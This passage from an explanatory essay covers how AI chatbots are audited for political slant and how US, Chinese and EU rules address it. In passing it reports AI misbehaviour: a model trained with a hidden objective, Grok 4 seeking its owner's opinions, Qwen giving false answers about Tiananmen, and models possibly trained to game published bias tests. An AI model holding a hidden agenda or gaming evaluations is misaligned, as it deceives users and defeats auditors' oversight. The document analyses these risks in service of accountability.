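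Auditors can also compare how often the detector flags each side, without relying on any single flag. Suppose 2% of answers about side A's claims are slanted and none about side B's. The same detector would flag 6.7% of the answers about A's claims and 5% of those about B's. With about 3,000 answers for each side, auditors would have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. This works only if the detector's false alarms fall equally on both sides. If it wrongly flagged 6.7% of the answers about A's claims and 5% of those about B's, auditors would see the same gap even when the fact-checker had no slant. They therefore need to test the detector on answers that people from both parties have already judged.

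### What developers can publish

Users can't run audits on this scale, but they can check what a developer discloses. xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. Published prompts can reveal slanted instructions, which are better evidence of an agenda than even a large number of lopsided verdicts. In February 2025, for example, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation.

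Finding no agenda in a published prompt is much weaker evidence than finding one. Outsiders can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, and an employee who changed it without permission, as xAI says happened in May 2025, would be unlikely to publish the change first. The prompt also doesn't show what the model learned in training. Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions even though its prompt didn't mention him, and no prompt would have revealed the objective that Marks and colleagues trained into their model.

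Published rules for a model's behaviour can help distinguish an agenda from a slant, because they state what the company was aiming for. If the rules tell a model to follow expert consensus, and it does so on tax cuts but not on rent control, the inconsistency looks more like a failure to carry out the policy than the policy itself. But a company can write a vague rule, such as "be balanced", that would allow either treatment, or give its raters more specific guidance in private. Users can also easily mistake the rules for a description of what the model does.

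Slant tests are more useful when outsiders can repeat them. Brookings criticizes OpenAI for providing no way to reproduce its test and little detail on how it developed the 500 prompts, and calls for a shared standard that third parties could apply. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun its test on a new model. But a company could train its model to do well on the published questions. An auditor could check for this by writing new questions of the same kind. If a model were even-handed on 95% of the published pairs but only 75% of the new ones, its published score would be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

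A change log would let users compare answers from before and after each listed change. In July 2025, Grok told an X user that misinformation and disinformation were the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. Brookings reports that he released a new version the next day, which gave low birth rates as its answer to the same question. This is unusually good evidence of an agenda because the owner publicly stated his intention and the answer changed to match. An ordinary log entry such as "improved factual accuracy" would have hidden that intention. A log can also miss changes that the developer didn't make, such as when a new partisan website appears and the assistant starts citing it.

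AI assistants could label the reliability of their sources, as NewsGuard's paid browser extension does, to warn readers about partisan sites that look like local newspapers. In NewsGuard's election audit, the chatbots almost never identified such sites as partisan. But a label rates the publisher rather than the article, new sites may not have one, and the rating company may be biased.

Users who judge a chatbot by its source labels can also get its politics wrong, at least as political quizzes measure them. Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets in Brookings' test, all of them conservative. But its answers scored left of centre on both quizzes, probably because it runs on Perplexity's technology.

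### The US government's neutrality rules

Governments can demand information that developers won't give the public. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Their developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

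The White House budget office followed with guidance on 11 December 2025. Reuters reported that it would oblige vendors to measure political bias, but the text is weaker than that. Its author, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, its data or the whole system
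- guides for users
- a way to report answers that break the rules

Agencies that think they need more may request the items on a second list, which includes the results of vendors' bias tests, the test methods and the system prompts. The guidance suggests they may need these for models that serve the public. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

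Agencies have since implemented the policy in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gave its contracting staff instructions in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, changed its wording several times. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March 2026 draft named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of forbidden dogma. The June draft dropped the example but set a stricter duty, requiring contractors to "ensure" neutrality rather than make commercial efforts towards it.

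GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause no longer bans partisan judgements and requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Contractors have seven days to tell the government about any change that materially increases bias, but they don't have to tell the public. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking.

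The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. In a memo of 20 October, it called compliance mandatory and supplied contract language that departments can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The government may also examine AI systems it does not buy. In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI answers, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

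### Can a definition of neutrality become an agenda?

There is a good case for rules of this kind, because a government shouldn't pay for a model that secretly favours one party, and most American audits have found that leading models lean left. A large buyer can also insist on documents that no user could obtain. The guidance gives paired political prompts, much like a swap test, as an example of a good bias test. The order exempts judgements that users can readily see, so it targets hidden agendas while leaving room for openly partisan products. But a developer could claim this exemption by arguing that a prompt on an obscure web page is readily accessible, even if hardly any users read it.

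The main objection is that the government decides what counts as ideological. Brookings points out that the order's list of ideological concepts includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study as factual questions. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. McSherry worries that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose content they dislike (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause still leaves some room for political misuse, though less than the drafts did.

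Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* notes that the March draft let the government use its own undisclosed benchmarks and set no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. Keeping the benchmarks secret prevents vendors from training a model to pass them, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether they are slanted.

A secret benchmark meant to prevent AI models from having an agenda could instead create one. Suppose it penalised unprompted remarks about discrimination but not unprompted remarks about crimes by immigrants. A vendor could pass by training its model to leave out the first kind of remark and keep the second. There is no evidence that any federal benchmark works this way, but vendors and users cannot rule it out.

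The guidance's longer list of requested disclosures includes changes vendors made to comply with other governments' regulations, but not changes they made to satisfy the U.S. government. Publishing both kinds of changes would help users see whose rules had shaped an answer.

One way to judge a neutrality rule is to imagine the other party enforcing it. If a new administration could force vendors to change accurate answers just by replacing the rule's list of dogmas, the rule depends on who governs. A test that compares error rates on settled claims from both sides would be much harder to manipulate, especially if people from both parties chose the claims.

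An official finding of bias could do harm even if it were wrong. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warnings of bias made people more resistant to a chatbot arguing for the consensus among economists. The strongest warning also reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy.

### Rules and audits in other countries

China's 2023 regulations require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A national standard on the safety of these services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Qwen models give false answers about Tiananmen Square, which shows that political control can reduce factual accuracy even when a user sees only a fluent reply.

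The European Union relies more on inspection. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot the European Commission designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on large online services (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission classed it as a very large search engine. OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, submit to independent audits and provide access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

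This could give researchers records of real answers from many accounts, which users lack. They could then look for a slant that appears only for certain people or during the week before an election, without needing the government to define the political centre first. But the duties apply to the search function, so a verdict that ChatGPT gives from its training alone might fall outside them. Auditors would also need to check individual verdicts for political slant, which a general review of risks could easily leave out. OpenAI had until the end of November 2026 to comply, so it is too early to know what the audits will cover.
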